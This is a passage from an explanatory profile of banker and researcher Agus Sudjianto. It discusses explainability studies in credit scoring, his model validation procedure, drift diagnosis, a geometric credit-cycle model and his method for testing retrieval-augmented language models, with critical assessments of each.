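The most relevant outside evidence is *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023), a study by FinRegLab and Stanford researchers. It used credit bureau records for just over 600,000 credit card applicants, with 652 inputs for each. A logistic regression on 44 of the inputs had an AUC of 0.820, while XGBoost with all 652 reached 0.871. Out of 100 pairs of one defaulter and one non-defaulter, XGBoost would rank about five more correctly than the logistic regression, a gain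 a lender might give up by staying with a simple model.

Seven companies, including Sudjianto's later employer H2O.ai, then applied their explanation tools to the same models. The researchers took the inputs each tool identified as reasons for a rejection, changed them in the applicant's favour and measured how far the predicted risk fell. With some tools, the predicted risk fell further than when the researchers changed inputs at random or changed inputs closely correlated with the identified ones. Other tools did no better than those comparisons.

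This contradicts Sudjianto's blanket statement that explainers are unreliable, since some passed. But it also gives a lender good reason to test a tool before trusting it, particularly with a complex model, where the gap between the best and worst tools was wider. Blattner and Spiess did not test whether inherently interpretable models do the job better, so the study cannot settle the argument. It does offer a hint about how much accuracy such models might give up. One company built a 20-input model with a method designed for transparency. The results do not identify it, but the least accurate of the six company models had an AUC of 0.844, so this one trailed XGBoost by at most 0.027.

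Correlated inputs are a harder problem for his claim. Suppose a lender records a, the number of card payments an applicant has missed, and b, the number of payments missed on all debts. If nearly all past borrowers had only card debt, a and b are almost always equal. A model that deducts 10a points then fits the data as well as one that deducts 10b or 5a + 5b. All three models are readable and would deduct 20 points from someone who had missed two card payments, but the reason for the deduction differs in each. An applicant who had missed two car-loan payments and no card payments would lose 0, 20 and 10 points respectively.

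A similar ambiguity can arise inside a single model. In GAMI-Net, adding any function of income to the income curve and subtracting it from the map for income and debt leaves every prediction unchanged. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and penalise overlap between the curves and the maps to make the split clearer. On the bank customer data, a stronger penalty cut their measure of overlap from 1.51 to 0.03 while the AUC stayed at 0.933, so the developers had to choose between equally accurate models on other grounds. Increasing the penalty another tenfold lowered the AUC to 0.919.

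Sudjianto's claim is strongest on the legal question of what the lender's own model scored. If the model deducts 10a, the applicant lost those points for missed card payments, even if another model would have used b. Giving a broader reason can also remove some of the ambiguity. Blattner and Spiess found that most disagreements between the better tools disappeared once they grouped related inputs, and under all three formulas in the example the reason would be "missed payments". But a readable formula cannot show a bank which input will still predict defaults when its customers change, or show a rejected applicant which debt to pay first.

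## What has he done since leaving Wells Fargo in 2024?

Sudjianto had retired from Wells Fargo by 30 April 2024, when he gave a seminar on high-risk machine learning, according to UNC Charlotte's *Developing Trustworthy AI*. On 20 June, H2O.ai announced that it had appointed him senior vice president for risk and technology. He would lead "AI safety, model risk management and alignment" for banks, insurers, governments and other regulated customers, according to the announcement, *H2O.ai Taps Agus Sudjianto to Make GenAI Trustworthy*. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend.

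He told GDS Link that he had wanted to build tools for testing generative AI and was looking for engineers who could build them quickly. He already knew the company because his group at Wells Fargo had long used its software.

UNC Charlotte announced his post there on 1 July. He co-teaches a course on model risk management, which he started with Professor Robert Fox, and advises the Center for TAIMing AI (Trustworthy AI through Model Risk Management). He hopes graduates will take the discipline into fields such as medicine, which he thinks has nothing like it. On 21 August 2026 UNC Charlotte still listed him as executive in residence, co-teacher and adviser. The latest dated evidence of his H2O.ai post is an October 2025 paper on which he listed the company as an affiliation.

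### A procedure for checking a bank's models

Sudjianto and Zhang (2024), in *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, set out how to validate a predictive model, drawing on more than a decade of work under the 2011 guidance. The validator starts with the model's business purpose, asks what could go wrong, and turns each danger into something measurable with an acceptable limit. The checks then run from the data to the model in daily use:

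| Stage | What the validator checks | Typical tests |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Records are complete, accurate and relevant | Count missing values, compare with outside sources, flag extreme values |
| Inputs | Each input has a sensible link to the outcome | Remove weak predictors, look for signs of cause and effect |
| Design | The method suits the purpose and is no more complex than it needs to be | Compare with simpler and more complex models |
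| Interpretability | People can see how the model reaches its results | Read the model's formula, or use post-hoc tools with caution |
| Fitting | The results do not depend on chance | Refit with resampled data and different random starting points |
| Outcomes | Where and how the model fails | Measure errors by segment, add noise to inputs, simulate a downturn |
| Monitoring | The model still works | Track accuracy, look for drift, revalidate on schedule or after a shock |

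Low-risk models need fewer of these checks. The outcome tests are largely the ones in PiML.

The test for cause and effect checks whether an input still helps to predict default once the bank knows the other inputs. For example, borrowers in one town may default more often, but if location doesn't improve a prediction based on income and credit history, it is probably not a cause. The test can only account for what the bank has recorded, so if the bank has no data on job security, location might seem to matter only because jobs at one town's main employer are insecure.

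The most useful part of the paper deals with a model whose errors have grown since launch. One possible cause is data drift, a change in the inputs, such as more applicants with heavy debts. Another is concept drift, in which the same kind of borrower behaves differently than before. Suppose a model predicts the loss on each loan, and its average error has risen from $280 to $520.

To tell the two causes apart, Sudjianto and Zhang match each new loan with the most similar loans in the data used to develop the model, then compare the errors. If the errors on the matched old loans also average $520, the mix of borrowers explains the increase. If they average only $280, borrowers' behaviour has probably changed and the bank may need to rebuild the model. The method only works if the old data contain similar loans, and in a crisis there may be few.

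The paper wrongly treats the population stability index, a common measure of data drift in banking, as another name for the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The two have different formulas. When the share of heavily indebted borrowers rises from 10% to 40%, the index is 0.54 and the divergence is 0.09 (using logarithms to base 2). A bank that set its alarm level for the index and then calculated the divergence could miss a large shift.

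The paper is a manual and contains no data on how many faulty models the procedure catches. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) cites it alongside the regulators' guidance.

### Why some recessions are worse for lenders

Sudjianto returned to the problem of crises in *Geometric Dynamics of Consumer Credit Cycles* (Sudjianto and Setiawan, 2025), which compares the 1990–91 recession with the 2008 crisis. Unemployment and credit defaults had a correlation of about 0.8 in both, yet 2008 was far more destructive. They argue that in 1990–91 people lost their jobs first and defaults followed after a predictable delay, while in 2008 defaults led banks to cut credit, which reduced spending, eliminated more jobs and caused more defaults.

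To capture the difference, they represent economic variables as vectors, which have a length and a direction, and multiply them using geometric algebra:

ab = a · b + a ∧ b

The inner product, a · b, measures how closely two vectors align, much like a correlation. The outer product, a ∧ b, measures the area of the parallelogram they span and the direction of the turn from one to the other. Sudjianto and Setiawan interpret the outer product as a sign of feedback.

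The formula alone cannot solve the puzzle. For two vectors of length 1 at an angle θ, the inner product is cos θ and the size of the outer product is sin θ. If the inner product is 0.8, the size of the outer product must be 0.6, so the outer product adds only the direction of the turn. Any further difference between the two recessions has to come from how the model builds its vectors and how it weights them over time.

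The model also compares the present with past quarters and gives the most similar ones the most weight. Using American data from 1980 to 2024, Sudjianto and Setiawan conclude that conditions in 2022–24 looked more like a manageable downturn than like 2008. They write that they mainly aim to explain the past, not to forecast, but they also claim that the method can give early warning of a crisis. That claim needs to be tested on a crisis outside the model's data, because those 45 years contain only 180 quarters and a handful of recessions.

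### Testing a language model

Sudjianto and Zhang say that the principles of validation also apply to generative AI, but that the detailed tests have to be different. A bank can compare a predicted default rate with the actual one, but when a language model answers a question, several different answers may be acceptable.

*Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) focuses on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant passages in a fixed collection of documents and a language model uses them to write an answer. A bank might use such a system to answer staff questions about its lending rules. Because the collection is fixed, testers know what the system should be able to answer.

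To write the questions, software first converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places passages with similar meanings close together. It shortens these lists, groups neighbouring passages into topics, and samples passages from each topic. A language model then writes questions about the sampled passages, from simple facts to problems that require several documents.

As with the engine simulations at Ford, testers have to cover a large space with a limited number of runs. If 5% of a bank's passages were about fraud, a random sample of 20 would have a 36% chance of including none of them, whereas sampling by topic ensures that fraud is covered. Since real users also ask questions that can't be answered from the documents, testers add unfamiliar topics, misleading questions and spelling mistakes.

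**Scoring the answers.** Four scores measure whether the passages are relevant to the question, and whether the answer is supported by the passages, covers them fully and addresses the question. The score for support, or groundedness, is:

groundedness = (1/k) Σ maxⱼ sim(aᵢ, cⱼ)

The answer has k sentences, aᵢ is one of them, and cⱼ is a sentence from the passages. The function sim measures how similar their embeddings are, with a maximum of 1. If the closest matches for an answer's three sentences score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, the groundedness is 0.75, and the system may have made up the sentence that scored 0.40.

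A false sentence can still score well if it closely resembles a true one, as "The late fee is $35" resembles "The late fee is $25". Sudjianto and colleagues therefore also use a model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another.

One of their two methods for measuring completeness can give a complete answer the same score as half of one. The method is meant to find the smallest total movement that would turn the passages' embeddings into the answer's, so a perfect copy should score zero. As a shortcut, they instead average the distances between every passage sentence and every answer sentence. Suppose the passages consist of two sentences that are a distance of 1 apart. An answer that repeats both scores (0 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.5, and an answer that repeats only one scores (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5. Their other method avoids this problem by looking for the closest match to each passage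 sentence.

To calibrate the automatic scores, people first label a sample of answers, for example as grounded or not grounded. A statistical model uses these labels to turn each score into the probability that a person would call the answer grounded. A second labelled sample then shows how reliable the probabilities are.

Suppose the second sample has 99 answers. For each one, the tester subtracts from 1 the probability the model gave to the person's label. For 90% confidence, the tester takes the 90th smallest result, as in PiML's reliability test. If that is 0.6, the method accepts any label with a probability of at least 0.4. An answer with an 80% chance of being grounded gets one label, "grounded". An answer with a 55% chance gets both labels, because 55% and 45% are both above 40%, so a person should review it.

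If new answers resemble the labelled ones, the accepted labels will include the human verdict at least 90% of the time on average. But an answer with both labels can never count as a mistake, so if half of the answers get both, the method could mislabel 20% of the others and still meet its target.

To find weak topics, testers compare the scores by topic, then by topic and question type together. The system might handle simple mortgage questions well but fail when the answer depends on two documents.

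The paper illustrates these steps with charts but reports no experiment. Sudjianto and colleagues do not say how often the calibrated scores agreed with people on new answers, or whether the method found more faults than a simpler one. They acknowledge that poorly defined topics could leave gaps and a small or uniform sample of human labels could distort the calibration.

They are wary of using a second language model to grade the answers, a popular alternative, because it may be wrong about the same things as the first and nobody can see how it produces its grades. Embeddings only partly avoid this problem. The similarity formula is easy to read, but the embeddings come from a neural network, and it isn't easy to see why the network places two sentences close together.

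WatersTechnology's *The bank quant who wants to stop genAI hallucinating* quotes Sudjianto as saying that interpretability can come from "understanding how the corpus of queries and answers are embedded". That can show a bank which questions the model gets wrong, but it does not reveal the model's exact calculation, which he asks for in lending.

He also has a commercial interest in the method. Three of the paper's five authors worked for H2O.ai, which released software based on it in March 2025 (date from AIwire, 2025). In the company's announcement, *New Model Validation Capabilities Ensure Transparency, Compliance, and Trust in AI*, he says "we ensure that AI-driven solutions meet the highest standards of accuracy". No test can ensure that, and the paper does not claim that one can. He was due to teach a course on validating generative AI in July 2025, according to Maven's *GenAI Validation*.

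### Model risk management and responsible AI

In the 2024 GDS Link interview, Sudjianto called generative AI powerful but "very very unreliable". He was happy to use it for a slide background, where a mistake does no harm, but not for a financial or medical decision without rigorous testing. He did see a use for it in lending, where staff process large numbers of documents. Language models have improved a great deal since 2024, so his judgement may not apply to current ones, and a bank would need to test the model it plans to use.

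He also told GDS Link that "the foundation of responsible AI is model risk management". The argument is convincing when a system has a fixed task. His procedure for language models starts by defining the system's purpose and limits, then bases the tests on that definition.

Nobody can do this in advance for a general-purpose assistant, which might draft a letter or give medical advice. No closed collection of documents can supply the questions, and success at one task may reveal little about another. A bank can get around this by approving each use separately, but a developer that releases the assistant to the public has no list of uses to approve. Agents add another difficulty because they might also take actions, such as moving money, and Sudjianto's method scores only what a system writes.

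The OCC's 2026 framework for examiners also starts with a system's purpose and permitted uses. Model risk management is one of its sixteen components, alongside others such as privacy, cybersecurity and recovery from failures. That is a smaller role than Sudjianto gives it, although several other components, including testing and independent challenge, are already part of a validator's job.
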